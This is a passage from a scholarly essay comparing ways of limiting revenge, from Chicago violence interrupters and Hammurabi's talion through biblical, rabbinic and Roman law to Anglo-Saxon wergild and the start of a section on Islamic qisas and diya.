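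That number is remarkable, but it is a count of settlements, not of lives saved. Some of the feuds might have stayed quiet anyway, and some families may have resumed theirs. Stanimirović, writing on customary peace settlements in the Western Balkans, maintains that feuds in Kosovo continued after it declared independence. The campaign also depended heavily on a common enemy. Nuer sections likewise dropped their internal quarrels only while they were fighting another section.

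### Street mediators in American cities

Some American cities pay mediators to prevent shootings. The best-known programme, CeaseFire, began in Chicago in 2000 and later took the name Cure Violence. Its "violence interrupters", many of them former gang members, try to find out who is planning a shooting and talk them out of it. They cannot arrest anyone, and they keep their distance from the police so that people will talk to them.

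Wesley Skogan and colleagues evaluated the programme in seven Chicago neighbourhoods in 2008, comparing each with similar areas that lacked it. In four of the seven, they linked it to a fall in shootings of roughly a fifth. A 2023 evaluation in Baltimore by Daniel Webster and colleagues found that homicides at the longest-running sites were about a third lower than expected during the first four years.

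Other cities did worse. Jeremy Wilson and Steven Chermak found in 2011 that a related programme in Pittsburgh had no effect on homicides and that serious assaults rose in the areas it served. Andrew Fox and colleagues reported in 2015 that assaults fell in Phoenix but shootings rose.

None of these evaluations assigned neighbourhoods at random. Cities tend to choose places where shootings have just peaked and would probably fall anyway, and comparison areas only partly correct for this. Each neighbourhood also has so few shootings that a few more or fewer can change the result. Street mediation seems to work sometimes, but not reliably.

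A street mediator has less to work with than a leopard-skin chief. He can help a young man back down without humiliation, but he usually has no safe house that enemies respect and no customary payment to offer. He also may not find anyone on either side who can promise that the others will keep the peace.

### Where the leverage came from

Mediators took care to belong to neither side. Many leopard-skin chiefs came from outside the dominant clan of the tribe they lived in, which Evans-Pritchard thought made them better suited to mediate between its branches. In the informal "worry courts" of the Enga, both parties give the mediating leaders small, equal sums. Neutrality is harder for a mediator who used to be in a gang, because the past that makes people on the street listen to him may also lead some of them to see him as an old enemy.

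A mediator's neutrality matters little if the people doing the fighting gain from war. Enga farmers lost gardens, schools and sons in the wars, and eventually wanted them to stop. Hired gunmen tend to die young, but they earn their living and fame from war. Devpolicy's *Slow peacebuilding to prevent the outbreak of fighting following peace* (2025) therefore recommends finding these men other work, ideally outside the province, and cites Wiessner's evidence that many would give up their weapons in exchange for such work.

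The threat of revenge backed most of the payments. Nuer could recite a tariff for injuries, such as ten cattle for a broken leg or a lost eye, but Evans-Pritchard never recorded anyone receiving such a payment except through a government court. Nuer told him that a victim would be paid if his relatives were strong enough to retaliate. Being in the right helped, because a man's kin would not fight for him otherwise, but a weak man in the right would probably get nothing, and he could not rely on a mediator to enforce his claim.

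The Enga courts served weaker victims somewhat better. Women brought 71 of the 132 marriage complaints in Wiessner's study, and in five of the six domestic violence cases she followed up, the payment exceeded the amount the court had ordered. Even so, magistrates granted some divorces partly because they feared a husband's violence would start a fight between two clans.

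## An eye for an eye in Babylonian, biblical and Roman law

Nuer custom set the compensation for a lost eye at ten cattle, but a victim with weak relatives had little hope of collecting them. Some ancient laws instead gave the victim a claim on the offender's eye. This rule, the lex talionis, appears in the eighteenth-century BC laws of the Babylonian king Hammurabi, in the Hebrew Bible, and in the Twelve Tables, a Roman law code of the fifth century BC. All three also let offenders pay money for some injuries.

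### Hammurabi and the older law books

Hammurabi's laws divided people into free men, commoners of lower rank, and slaves. Under sections 196 to 201, a free man who blinded another free man lost an eye. If he blinded a commoner he paid 60 shekels of silver, and if he blinded a slave he paid half the slave's value. Schmid's *The monetization and demonetization of the human body* compares these rules with the older laws of the Sumerian king Ur-Nammu and the city of Eshnunna. The payments below are in shekels, and a day labourer earned about six shekels a year.

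| Harm | Ur-Nammu, c. 2100 BC | Eshnunna, c. 1770 BC | Hammurabi, c. 1750 BC: free victim | Hammurabi: commoner victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye | – | 60 | an eye | 60 |
| Tooth | 2 | 30 | a tooth | 20 |
| Broken bone | 60 | 20 to 30 | a bone | 60 |
| Nose cut off | 40 | 60 | – | – |
| Slap | – | 10 | 60 | 10 |
| Unintended death in a brawl | – | 40 | 30 | 20 |

The punishment matched the injury only between people of equal rank. A free man who slapped someone of higher rank received 60 lashes in public, and a slave who slapped a free man lost an ear. The rule also seems to have covered only deliberate injuries. A man who wounded another in a brawl owed only the doctor's fee if he swore that he had not meant to do it.

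Some of Hammurabi's penalties fell on the offender's child. If a man struck a free man's pregnant daughter and she died, the penalty was the death of the attacker's own daughter. If a badly built house collapsed and killed the owner's son, the builder's son had to die. These rules matched one father's loss to the other's by punishing a child who had done nothing.

As the table shows, Ur-Nammu's laws punished murder with death but charged silver for injuries, some 350 years before Hammurabi. This conflicts with the steady progress historians long described, from unlimited revenge to an eye for an eye and then to money. *The Rise and Fall of Communal Liability in Ancient Law* (Parisi and Dari-Mattiacci, 2003) still sets out a sequence of this kind, ending in fixed money penalties. Scholars published the laws of Ur-Nammu and Eshnunna only around the middle of the twentieth century, when the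 older account was already well established.

Schmid warns against simply reversing the old sequence, and the dates support his warning. Only about twenty years separate Eshnunna's laws from Hammurabi's, so the two may reflect different local traditions rather than two stages of one development. People may also have taken eyes for eyes long before anyone wrote laws down. But the written record does not support the idea that payment in Mesopotamia grew out of talion.

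Schmid argues that mutilation replaced fines in royal law because penalties had come to serve deterrence as well as compensation. The fine for a tooth had already risen from 2 shekels to 30, a much larger increase than for other injuries, so inflation alone cannot explain it. He also sees talion as a privilege of the free class. A rich man who blinded a commoner could pay a fine, but his wealth did not protect him if he blinded another free man.

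### The biblical rules

The phrase "eye for eye" occurs three times in the first five books of the Bible, each time in a different setting.

In Exodus 21, two men are fighting and one of them hits a pregnant woman. If she miscarries but suffers no other harm, the offender pays what her husband demands, subject to the judges. If there is further harm, he must give "life for life, eye for eye, tooth for tooth", and so on through eight items. Leviticus 24 orders that a man who maims his neighbour suffer the same injury. Deuteronomy 19 requires that a false witness suffer whatever he had planned for the man he accused.

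These rules broke with Hammurabi's in two ways. An owner who knocked out a slave's eye or tooth had to free the slave, so the penalty benefited the slave. Deuteronomy 24:16 forbids putting fathers to death for their sons' crimes, or sons for their fathers'. Wright (2019) argues in *How Exodus Revises the Laws of Hammurabi* that whoever wrote Exodus 21 knew Hammurabi's laws and deliberately put "life for life" where Hammurabi had required the death of the offender's daughter. The two sets of laws treat the same cases in much the same order. But archaeologists have found fragments of cuneiform law at Hazor, in what is now northern Israel, and *An Eye for an Eye or for Shekels* (2024) takes them as a sign that the biblical rule had local Canaanite roots.

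Parisi and Dari-Mattiacci offer an economic reason for the move away from punishing relatives. When a whole clan answers for each member, relatives have good reason to restrain one another. This works well in a clan of 12, where each person has a one in twelve chance of being killed in retaliation, but poorly in a clan of 600. As groups grew, individual liability became the better deterrent. The comparison between Israel and Babylon counts against this theory. According to the Abdorrahman Boroumand Foundation's *Lex Talionis* (2017), Israel was a rural society of small towns, and Jerusalem at its largest covered about 15% of the area of the main Mesopotamian cities. Yet Babylon, the more urban society, had the law that punished a builder by killing his son.

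### The avenger of blood

Bloch (2022), in *Blood Vengeance in Ancient Near Eastern Context*, describes the separate procedure for killings in Numbers 35. A killer could flee to one of several cities of refuge. The assembly then decided whether he had killed on purpose, considering the weapon and any grudge he had held against the victim. If the killing was deliberate, the assembly left him to the "avenger of blood", a relative of the victim, who killed him. Otherwise he returned to the city of refuge and had to stay there until the high priest died. An avenger who caught him outside the city could kill him without guilt.

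Bloch sees this as a compromise between the state and the clans. The assembly decided who deserved to die, which made revenge less likely to fall on the wrong man, but a relative still did the killing. Exile gave the dead man's family time to calm down. It also imposed a heavy penalty even on an accidental killer.

Numbers 35 also forbade taking a ransom from a murderer, or from an accidental killer who wanted to go home early. The ban stopped rich men from buying their way out of a murder. It also ruled out the kind of payment that Montenegrin and Nuer families used to end feuds, so peace depended on both families accepting the assembly's verdict. Exodus allowed a ransom in one case, when an ox killed someone after its owner had ignored warnings that it was dangerous.

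Other societies in the region disagreed about whether payment could replace the death penalty. Under the Middle Assyrian laws of the twelfth century BC, the head of the victim's household could kill the murderer or take his property. But about six centuries earlier, when a kidnapper's brother offered silver to a district governor on the Euphrates, the governor answered, "Will silver be paid in a capital case?"

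### How the rabbis turned the eye into money

By about AD 200 the rabbis had settled on payment for injuries. The Mishnah, their first great collection of law, lists five things that an offender owes: the lasting damage, pain, medical care, lost work and humiliation. Sefaria's *Lex Talionis* gives the method for valuing the lasting damage. The judges compare the price the victim would have fetched as a slave before and after the injury. If he would have sold for 100 before he lost his eye and 70 afterwards, the offender owes 30 for the damage.

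In the Talmud, which records several centuries of debate on the Mishnah, the rabbis look for a basis in scripture for requiring payment instead of an eye (Bava Kamma 83b–84a). One argument rests on Leviticus, which mentions striking a person alongside striking an animal. A man who strikes an animal pays for it, so a man who strikes a person should pay too. Rabbi Shimon ben Yohai asked how a court could apply the rule to a blind man who had blinded somebody, since the law had to be the same for everyone. Rabbi Dostai ben Yehuda asked how a small eye could make up for a large one. The Talmud rejects Dostai's argument, as Hadran's *Bava Kamma 84* shows, because a court executes a murderer whatever his size. It rejects several other proofs but keeps the conclusion, which suggests that the rabbis were more certain of the practice than of any one argument for it.

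Some modern scholars think the rabbis were right that "an eye for an eye" originally meant payment. Doron (1969), in *A New Look at an Old Lex*, points out that the Hebrew verb in "you shall give life for life" is the one Exodus 21 uses for paying money, such as compensation for an injured man's lost time. Hammurabi's laws describe the injury in full when they require mutilation, and use the short form "ox for ox" when they require replacement. Numbers 35 forbids ransom only for killing, which suggests that payment was allowed for injuries.

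This case is fairly strong for Exodus, and Schmid and Wright reach the same conclusion. It is much weaker for Leviticus, where the offender is to suffer what he did. Doron replies that such phrases can be loose, as when Samson says he has done to the Philistines as they did to him, though the two acts were quite different. That is possible, but the plain sense of Leviticus is literal, and Doron admits that nobody can prove the point either way.

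The rabbinic payment did not depend on how dangerous the victim was, so a mild-tempered man with no relatives could in principle claim the same sum as anyone else. He still needed a court that could make the offender pay, and rabbis in Babylonia lacked the ordination required to award most such damages. According to Hadran, they could rule on common losses such as injuries to oxen but not on injuries to people.

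### Rome and the right to settle

Under the Twelve Tables, a man who maimed another's limb was subject to talion only if the two did not reach a settlement. Payment was therefore the expected outcome. By contrast, a Greek law that Schmid attributes to the lawgiver Zaleucus required an eye for an eye and allowed no substitute. The ban suggests that people were inclined to offer substitutes.

### A cap on revenge

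On the most familiar reading, talion set an upper limit on retaliation. The Scholar's Stage describes it as a deterrent to avengers as well as criminals, since a man who took two eyes for one had done wrong himself.

Fon and Parisi, in *Revenge and Retaliation*, model the effect of such a limit. Two sides each choose how much harm to inflict, from 0 to 1. Suppose inflicting full harm is worth 8 to the stronger side and 6 to the weaker one, in plunder or satisfaction, and suffering harm *s* lowers a side's payoff by 10*s*². With no rule, each side does better by attacking as hard as it can, whatever the other does. The stronger side ends with 8 − 10 = −2, and the weaker with 6 − 10 = −4.

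If a rule then lets a victim return as much harm as he received but no more, and lets the other side return any excess, the stronger side knows that it will suffer whatever it inflicts. Its payoff is therefore 8*s* − 10*s*², which is highest when *s* is 0.4. At that point it gets 1.6 and the weaker side gets 0.8. Both sides are better off than without the rule, although the violence continues.

The model assumes that everyone agrees on how much harm each side has done and on when they are even. Albanian families had a similar rule, one life for one life, but often disagreed about whether the last killing had settled the matter.

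A cap might also make revenge too mild to deter. Parisi, Pi and colleagues argue in *Deterrence of Wrongdoing in Ancient Law* that this is less of a problem for violence than for theft. Suppose an attacker gains 10 by putting out someone's eye and would lose 100 if he lost his own. A one-in-ten chance of punishment is enough to cancel his gain. In the example of the stolen cow, punishment had to be nearly certain, which may be why Exodus demanded five oxen for a stolen ox that the thief had slaughtered or sold.

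The view that "an eye for an eye" was meant to limit vengeance fits the Bible better than Babylonian law. In Genesis, God threatens sevenfold vengeance on anyone who kills Cain, and one-for-one retaliation is plainly milder. In Mesopotamia, however, the older written penalty for blinding a man was 60 shekels, so Hammurabi's rule made the penalty for injuring a free man harsher.

### A licence for revenge

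The same rule can also be read as permission: a man blinded in an attack may lawfully blind his attacker. Without the rule, his retaliation would be a new wrong, which the attacker's family may feel entitled to avenge.

Fon and Parisi note that such norms could make revenge a duty as well as a right. Each of the dead man's relatives would prefer that someone else take the risk of hunting the killer, so perhaps none of them would do it. Making one relative the avenger solves this problem. In Salon's *The fine art of revenge* (2006), the historian William Ian Miller says that a man who took less than an eye for an eye looked like a coward.

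Numbers 35 is the best evidence for this reading because it lets the avenger kill without guilt. The rules on injuries fit it less well. Deuteronomy addresses judges, not victims, when it forbids pity for a false witness. Leviticus also tells Israelites not to take vengeance on their own people, a few chapters before its talion law.

### A right that the offender must buy back

Miller prefers a third reading, that talion was the opening position in a negotiation. If he puts out your eye, he says, then "instantly, my eye becomes yours." You can take it or sell it back to him. He will pay a great deal to keep it, probably much more than an official would have awarded you.

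Suppose the offender would pay up to 100 to keep his eye, and taking it is worth 30 to the victim. Parisi, Pi and colleagues point out that any price between the two leaves both men better off than mutilation would. If the men split the difference, the price is 65. The table shows how the result changes with the value each man places on the eye.

| Most the offender will pay | Worth of the eye to the victim | Result |
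|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | Offender pays 65 |
| 100 | 90 | Offender pays 95 |
| 500 | 30 | Offender pays 265 |
| 20, all he owns | 30 | Offender loses his eye |

A rich man pays more because he has more to spend on saving his eye. Under a fixed tariff like Eshnunna's, or those English kings later issued, he would have paid the same as anyone else. The poor man in the last row fares worst because he values his eye as much as anyone does but cannot raise enough to keep it.

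In the second row, a vindictive victim who badly wants the offender's eye still gets more than a milder one with the same injury, 95 compared with 65. If the milder man values his own lost eye at 100, he is still 35 short. The offender pays the full value of an eye, as Miller expects, only if the victim can make him pay the most he would give to keep his own.

Parisi, Pi and colleagues conclude from their model that bargaining can also weaken deterrence. Suppose a man would gain 70 by blinding his rival. If he were certain to lose an eye worth 100 to him, he would not attack. If he expects to pay 65 to keep the eye, he gains 5 by attacking, so he does. If the victim is vindictive and the price is 95, he would lose 25, so he does not attack.

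The sentence in the Twelve Tables does not specify who carries out the talion if the talks fail, and the victim's bargaining power depends heavily on this. A gentle or frightened man who has to do it himself has little to bargain with, since the offender can guess that he never will. The threat is credible whatever the victim's temper if officials carry it out automatically.

The bargaining reading fits Roman law very well, and it also fits qisas, the Islamic law of retaliation, which lets victims accept payment instead. It partly fits Exodus, where the husband of the injured woman names a sum and the judges review it. It fits Hammurabi's laws less well, because they state when a penalty is to be paid in silver and never mention a free man buying back his eye. Miller insists that talion was a rule about what one private person owed another, not a criminal law issued by a government. That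 seems wrong for Babylon, if Schmid is right that Hammurabi's penalties were meant to deter. Miller also came to the subject through the Icelandic sagas, which were written some 3,000 years after Hammurabi.

### How often anyone lost an eye

There is very little evidence that courts applied the rule literally. Schmid knows of only one surviving document about a bodily injury from Hammurabi's period, in which the offender had to pay 3⅓ shekels for a slap. That is a third of the amount in Eshnunna's laws and far below the 60 shekels that Hammurabi's laws set for a slap between free men. Schmid regards the law collections as difficult cases that learned scribes wrote up as examples, not as codes that bound judges. The Boroumand Foundation reports that there is no recorded case of ancient Israelites mutilating an offender under the talion rule.

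One document about a slap cannot show that Babylonians never blinded anyone. The bargaining reading would also predict the lack of cases, because if the threat makes the offender pay, there is no mutilation to record. We would expect the same lack of cases if the rule was never more than a scribe's example. Parisi (2000), in *The Genesis of Liability in Ancient Law*, assumes that literal talion fell out of use soon after people wrote it down, but for Babylon and Israel it is hard to show that it was ever in regular use.

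Revenge for a death is better documented. Bloch describes a letter from the eighteenth century BC about a young man held for ransom in Andarig, a small kingdom in northern Mesopotamia. His father had brought 25 of the 30 shekels the captor wanted and had gone home to find the rest when the captor suddenly died. The dead man's brothers accused the prisoner of murder. A foreign envoy, who thought the gods might have killed the captor, begged the local ruler to stop the execution. The ruler replied that he would not have spared the prisoner for 100 shekels, and handed him over to the brothers, who ran a rope through his nose, cut off his ears, skinned his chest and dragged him around the city thirty times. The brothers took only one life for their brother's, but the prisoner was quite possibly innocent, and the rule did not limit how they could kill him.

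## Wergild and the king's peace in England, c. 600 to 1200

Around 600, King Æthelberht of Kent issued the oldest surviving laws in English. They required a man who put out another's eye to pay him 50 shillings, half the ordinary payment for killing a man. The victim had no right to take an eye in return. By 1200, the king's judges in England could sentence a killer to death or mutilation, and the dead man's family had no legal right to a payment.

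### A killing and an injury in Kent

A free man who killed another owed the dead man's kin a wergild, a sum that depended on the victim's rank. Oliver (2002), in *Æthelberht's "Code"*, translates the sum for a free man as "an ordinary person-price, 100 shillings". The killer had to pay 20 shillings at the open grave, when the dead man's relatives were together and probably at their angriest, and the rest within 40 nights, in his own money or in sound goods. He also owed the king 50 shillings, for a total of 150. If he left the country, his own kin owed half the wergild.

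The laws set no deadline for paying for a lost eye and gave the king no share. The tariff for injuries ran down the body from the hair to the toenails. A thumb cost 20 shillings and the four fingers 9, 4, 6 and 11, which together made 50, the same as an eye or a foot. The Ames Foundation's *Aethelberht's Laws*, an outline for a university seminar, notes how carefully somebody had related the payments to one another. Humiliation counted too, since a black bruise cost half as much again if clothing did not cover it. A broken thigh cost 12 shillings, but if the man was lame afterwards, friends had to arbitrate, the only case in which the tariff left the sum open.

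### Rank, fines and protection

English law had separate words for three kinds of payment. *Bot* was compensation to the person wronged. *Wite* was a fine to the king, or to a lord with the right to collect it. *Mundbyrd* was the payment for violating someone's protection, or *mund*, which covered his household and guests. In Kent this payment was 6 shillings for a freeman's protection, 12 for a nobleman's and 50 for the king's. Anyone who killed a person in a nobleman's house therefore owed the nobleman 12 shillings, besides what he owed for the death.

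Wergilds rose steeply with rank. The table gives them for seventh-century Kent and for the neighbouring kingdom of Wessex under King Ine, in about 700. A Kentish shilling was worth 20 pence and a West Saxon one only 5.

| Rank | Kent | Wessex |
|---|---|---|
| Nobleman | 300 shillings (6,000 pence) | 1,200 shillings (6,000 pence) |
| Middle rank | – | 600 shillings (3,000 pence) |
| Freeman | 100 shillings (2,000 pence) | 200 shillings (1,000 pence) |
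| Freedman, three grades | 80, 60 or 40 shillings | – |

A high wergild protected a man, but it could also be expensive for him, because by the end of the seventh century a captured thief could sometimes save his life by paying his own wergild. Sides (2017), in *A Life's Worth*, suggests that in both uses the money took the place of a life, either the one the killer had ended or the one the thief was about to lose.

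### Alfred's siege rules and the making of peace

Alfred, king of Wessex from 871 to 899, let men attack their enemies but made them wait first. A man who knew his enemy was at home had to ask for justice before fighting him. If he was strong enough to surround the house, he could keep his enemy inside for seven days but not attack. If the enemy then gave up his weapons, the besieger had to hold him unharmed for another 30 days and send word to his kinsmen and friends. A man too weak to mount a siege had to seek help from the ealdorman, the king's chief official in the district, and then from the king. Men could fight for a lord, or for a kinsman who had been wrongly attacked, but never against their own lord.

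These rules gave the two families up to 37 days to reach a settlement. The penalty for ignoring them was small. Lambert (2009), in *Protection, Feud and Royal Power*, calculates that killing a man in his own home added at most 5.5% of his wergild to the cost.

A law code King Edmund issued in the 940s and a closely related text, *Wergeld*, describe how families made peace. The killer first sent an advocate to promise the wergild. The dead man's family then promised the killer safe conduct to come and make the pledge in person. For a nobleman's wergild he needed twelve sureties, eight from his father's kin and four from his mother's. Everyone on both sides then pledged on a single weapon to respect the king's protection.

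Payments followed at intervals of 21 days. When the dead man was a nobleman, the first was 120 shillings for his children, brothers and father. The second went to his lord, the third was a fine for fighting, and the fourth began to pay off the rest of the wergild. Anyone who broke the king's protection in the meantime forfeited his property, and the king decided whether he lived. In Montenegro a guarantor had to kill whoever broke a truce. In England the king took on that role. He seems to have done so in practice, since Domesday Book, the royal survey of 1086, lists fighting after an oath among the offences whose penalties he kept for himself in part of north-west England.

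### Edmund's law on disowning a killer

Edmund complained of the many unjust fights among his people. Under his code, a killer had to "bear the feud" himself unless he paid the full wergild within twelve months with the help of his friends. The killer's kin were still lawful targets, but they could now escape both the feud and the debt if they disowned him and gave him neither food nor shelter. A kinsman who later took him in forfeited all his property and became a target himself. If the dead man's relatives took revenge on kinsmen who had kept to these terms, the avengers also forfeited all their property and became enemies of the king and his friends.

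Suppose a killer owed 200 shillings and had ten kinsmen. They could pay 20 shillings each, or disown him and keep their money. Once they disowned him, the law directed revenge at the wrongdoer, as Friedman thinks any feud system must. But the option to disown him also gave his kinsmen less reason to restrain him beforehand. If he fled, the dead man's family might get neither money nor revenge, whereas in Æthelberht's Kent they would still have received half the wergild.

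Lambert doubts that the law had much effect. Edmund was stabbed to death in May 946, at most three and a half years after issuing it. Cnut, who became king in 1016, borrowed widely from earlier laws but left this one out. To use the law, a family also had to disown a relative who had killed, which was shameful. The family would lose its honour and still not be safe if its enemies did not believe that the king would punish them for attacking it.

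Edmund may have taken the idea from his predecessor Æthelstan, who used almost the same threat against people who avenged thieves. Ine had already required a thief's kinsmen to swear that they would not take revenge on his captor. Such a rule could stop a lawful punishment from leading to more killing, but it was hard to enforce. Æthelstan had to order some powerful families to leave their home districts, on pain of death if they returned.

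### What money could not settle

Some offences were too serious to be settled by payment. Under Alfred's laws, a man who plotted against his lord's life forfeited his own life and all his property to that lord. Cnut's laws listed flagrant *morð* among the offences that were *botleas*, or beyond compensation. *Morð*, the origin of the word murder, covered only some deliberate killings. Lambert thinks it usually meant a secret killing, in which the killer hid the body or did not own up.

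The *Leges Henrici Primi*, an early twelfth-century legal compilation, describes what an honest avenger had to do after a killing. He had to leave the dead man's horse and weapons, lay him on his shield with his head to the west, and report the killing to the first person he met and to the nearest village. The Albanian Kanun had a similar rule. A killing that was openly declared could still be settled by payment.

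Kings also increased the penalties for violence by extending their own protection, the king's peace. Someone who broke it offended the king as well as the victim. Edmund applied this to attacks on people inside a house. The attacker forfeited all his property, and the king decided whether he lived. By about 1000 the penalty in London for breaking the king's peace was £5, or 240 West Saxon shillings.

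The table shows how this changed the cost of killing a West Saxon freeman. It uses Ine's rates for the lord's compensation and the fine for fighting because no later law before the Conquest restates them, so its figures for the year 1000 are only approximate.

| Payment | Recipient | Killed in the open | Killed in a house |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wergild | Dead man's kin | 200 | 200 |
| Compensation for the lord's loss | Dead man's lord | 30 | 30 |
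| Fine for fighting | King or a lord | 120 | 120 |
| Attack in a house | King | – | 240 |
| Total, in shillings | | 350 | 590 |

The king now received more for an attack in a house than the dead man's family did. Under Alfred, an ordinary householder had received 6 shillings for a fight under his roof, and the king had claimed nothing for the breach of his own protection.

### Royal prosecution after the Conquest

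William I, who conquered England in 1066, protected his foreign followers by heavily fining any district where one of them was killed if nobody produced the killer. Wergild survived for the English, and the *Leges Henrici Primi* still required a man who killed an Englishman to compensate the victim's relatives and lord.

In 1130 the royal accounts recorded that William FitzRoger owed two marks of gold, worth £12, to "have peace" over the death of William del Rotur. He still had to answer in court if anyone accused him. The historian Naomi Hurnard read this as a pardon for a crime against the king. Lambert thinks FitzRoger was at least partly buying protection from the dead man's relatives. If so, revenge was still a danger in 1130, and the king could make money by selling protection from it.

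In 1166 Henry II's Assize of Clarendon ordered local juries to name suspected robbers, murderers and thieves. By the 1180s the law book known as *Glanvill* counted homicide among the crown's criminal cases, punishable by death or the loss of a limb. A relative could still accuse the killer in the king's court and offer to prove the charge in combat. But the family had lost the choice that Islamic law gives a victim's heirs between retaliation and compensation (diya).

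Under Henry II, a jury could accuse a killer if no relative of the victim came forward. This did more for victims without kin than wergild had done, because the case no longer needed a relative, or someone acting as one, who might otherwise take revenge. Laws of the early eleventh century had partly addressed the problem by having the king act as kinsman to any foreigner or clergyman who had no other protector. The king would either collect compensation or take vengeance on that person's behalf.

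### Did kings suppress feud?

On the older view, kings gradually suppressed feud. The legal historian A. W. B. Simpson, whose 1981 essay accompanies Oliver's translation, sees the Anglo-Saxon laws as part of a long process that ended the right of retaliation. Patrick Wormald thought that kings had largely completed this process by 1066. In his reading, Edmund followed the Frankish emperor Charlemagne in prohibiting feud in principle. He suggested that late Anglo-Saxon kings may even have begun to claim a state monopoly on violence, the sole right to use or permit force, and that the Normans then brought feud back.

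Lambert replies that Edmund left the dead man's family free to kill the killer, and that later texts take such revenge for granted. Under the laws of Æthelred and Cnut, the relatives of a priest who had killed someone had to help him pay or bear the feud with him. A monk's relatives did not have to, because he had left his kin when he entered the monastery. The rules of a guild of thegns, or minor nobles, in Cambridge from the late tenth or the eleventh century explicitly required the whole guild to avenge a member if his killer refused to pay £8. If a member killed out of necessity to avenge a wrong, the others helped him pay the wergild, but if he killed "foolishly and wantonly" he had to bear the consequences himself.

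Wormald relied more on recorded cases than on the laws, but he found only nine homicides for the whole Anglo-Saxon period. Most involved special circumstances, such as the killing of a royal official. Lambert finds only two that might show a king punishing an ordinary killing. In one, a man named Wistan forfeited land to King Æthelred for a killing described as "unjust" without explanation. In the other, a man named Osgot gave up land after killing someone called Styrcyr, but to an abbot rather than to the king.

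Lambert's own explanation is based on the difference between protection and prohibition. A prohibition forbids an act regardless of who the victim is, while a protection covers certain people or places and makes anyone who harms them answer to the protector. Kindreds, lords, churches and guilds protected people, and kings added their own protections. Kings could make killing very risky without abolishing feud. By the twelfth century, royal protections covered so many people that a general ban on violence would have been a small change.

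Paul Hyams, in *Rancor and Reconciliation in Medieval England* (2003), is more interested in the people who wanted revenge. According to Lambert, he thinks that injured families before the Conquest chose between court and feud partly by comparing their own strength with their enemy's. Hyams also warns that people did not stop wanting vengeance when kings began to punish killers. But he credits the thirteenth-century royal judges with finding out about nearly every unnatural death and discouraging private settlements, and says that open feuding "became so much rarer".

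Lambert has the stronger argument about the period before 1066, since respectable thegns are unlikely to have written down a duty of revenge if the king had outlawed it. His case for linking the end of the old system to 1166 is weaker. The Assize of Clarendon refers to murderers, and *Glanvill* distinguishes murder from ordinary homicide, so the assize covered all killings only if the word was meant loosely. Lambert admits this. His best evidence is a group of miracle stories set in the following decade, in which saints free people whom the king's officers had jailed for homicide. These suggest that ordinary killers were in danger from the king by then, but they cannot show exactly when the law changed.

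### Who gained from the fines

Kings shared the money from fines with churches and lords. Ine's fine for fighting was 120 shillings, but a monastery could claim all of it if the fight broke out there, and an ealdorman could claim half for a fight in his house. Kings later granted such rights widely, and Lambert thinks that by 1066 the fine was more likely to go to a lord than to the king. Kings held on more firmly to the £5 penalties for breaking their own protection, so they had a reason to extend that protection.

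King Edmund took everything from a man who attacked someone in a house, which left nothing for the householder or the victim's family. The fixed penalty of £5 left them something to claim. Lambert suspects that kings retreated from Edmund's penalty because it hurt powerful men whose help they needed to enforce the law.

After 1166 the crown took a convicted killer's goods and held his land for a year and a day before it passed to his lord. A freeman's kin could once gain 200 shillings by pursuing his killer, but now they gained only the killer's punishment. A private payment could still suit both families better than a trial, which is presumably why the judges had to discourage it.

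### Fixed prices and real feuds

A fixed price could prevent revenge by making it easier for families to settle. Suppose the killer's kin would pay up to 260 shillings to avoid a feud, and the dead man's kin would accept anything above 140. They could agree on any sum between the two, but each offer might sound like an insult. A legal price of 200 gives them a figure neither side has chosen, so neither looks weak for accepting it. Simpson similarly argues that haggling between angry families was dangerous. He thinks Æthelberht's tariff was optional, and that churchmen wanted to persuade people that taking money instead of blood was not shameful. The English church did reward payment in the late seventh century. A man who killed to avenge a relative did seven to ten years of penance, but only half that if he paid his victim's family the legal price.

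The Ames Foundation is more doubtful that the laws introduced payment as an alternative, and the laws do contain signs that families already negotiated. The sums were also very high. A Kentish freeman's wergild would have bought 400 sheep at the London prices of three centuries later, and the 350 shillings due in Wessex for killing a freeman in the open would have bought 350. The Ames Foundation thinks very few families of ordinary freemen could have found 400 sheep. Lambert thinks payment was a little more feasible, because richer families could pool their wealth and Ine let them pay partly in weapons or slaves.

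In practice, people probably treated the legal sums as a starting point. Edmund ordered that nobody should forgive the lord's compensation or the fine for fighting, which suggests that people did not always pay in full. Edgar (king from 959 to 975) instead told judges to reduce payments as far as was justifiable before God and "tolerable before the world". Simpson thinks that in Æthelberht's time many killers either paid less than the law demanded or became slaves to work off the debt.

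Nobody knows how often such settlements held. Usable counts of killings begin only with the royal court rolls of the thirteenth century, and collections of earlier cases contain very few homicides. The only Anglo-Saxon feud we know in any detail was between two noble families in the north.

The feud began in 1016, when a lord named Thurbrand, with King Cnut's connivance, ambushed and killed Earl Uhtred of Bamburgh as he entered the king's hall. Uhtred's son Ealdred killed Thurbrand, and Thurbrand's son Carl then tried for some time to kill Ealdred. The two eventually made peace, swore brotherhood and planned a pilgrimage to Rome. While they were delayed, Carl entertained Ealdred at his hall and then killed him in a nearby wood. In the winter of 1073–74, Ealdred's grandson Waltheof sent men to kill Carl's sons and grandsons at a feast. They spared one, apparently for his good character.

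The account mentions no wergild or royal punishment. Lambert cautions that these families were too powerful, and too far from the centre of royal power, to tell us much about how ordinary people behaved. We know the details only because a Durham writer was interested in land that the bishopric had lost.

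## Retaliation, blood money and pardon in Islamic law, Iran and Pakistan

Islamic law allows a murder victim's family to settle for money, which English law had stopped allowing by the late twelfth century. It treats a deliberate killing largely as a wrong to the victim's heirs, who may demand equal retaliation (qisas), accept a payment (diya) or forgive the killer without payment. State courts in Iran and Pakistan now administer this choice, so the family can decide whether the state hangs the killer.

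### What the Quran changed

In pre-Islamic Arabia, a killing could bring revenge on anyone in the killer's tribe. Ahmadian's *Historical Evolution and Contemporary Challenges of Qisas in Law* lists older practices that included killing a murderer's son and killing several men to avenge one victim of high rank.

Quran 2:178 prescribes retaliation for killings: a free man for a free man, a slave for a slave, a woman for a woman. Traditional commentaries explain this list as a response to strong tribes that had demanded a free man's life for a dead slave and a man's life for a dead woman. The verse then allows the victim's heir to waive the penalty. If he does, he should ask for payment fairly and the killer should pay it willingly. Anyone who attacks after such a settlement, including in revenge, faces "a painful punishment".

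Quran 5:45 restates the biblical rule of a life for a life and an eye for an eye, and adds that giving up the right to retaliate as charity atones for sins. Other verses also encourage forgiveness. Asif's *An introduction to sharia law and the death penalty* cites 42:40, which allows an equal injury in return for an injury but says that God rewards the person who forgives.

Arabs had compensated for killings with camels before Islam, and 100 camels remained the traditional diya, or blood money, for a free Muslim man. The larger change was that an avenger could now lawfully kill only the killer, and nobody could torture him. If the killing was accidental, the killer's male relatives on his father's side still shared the payment.

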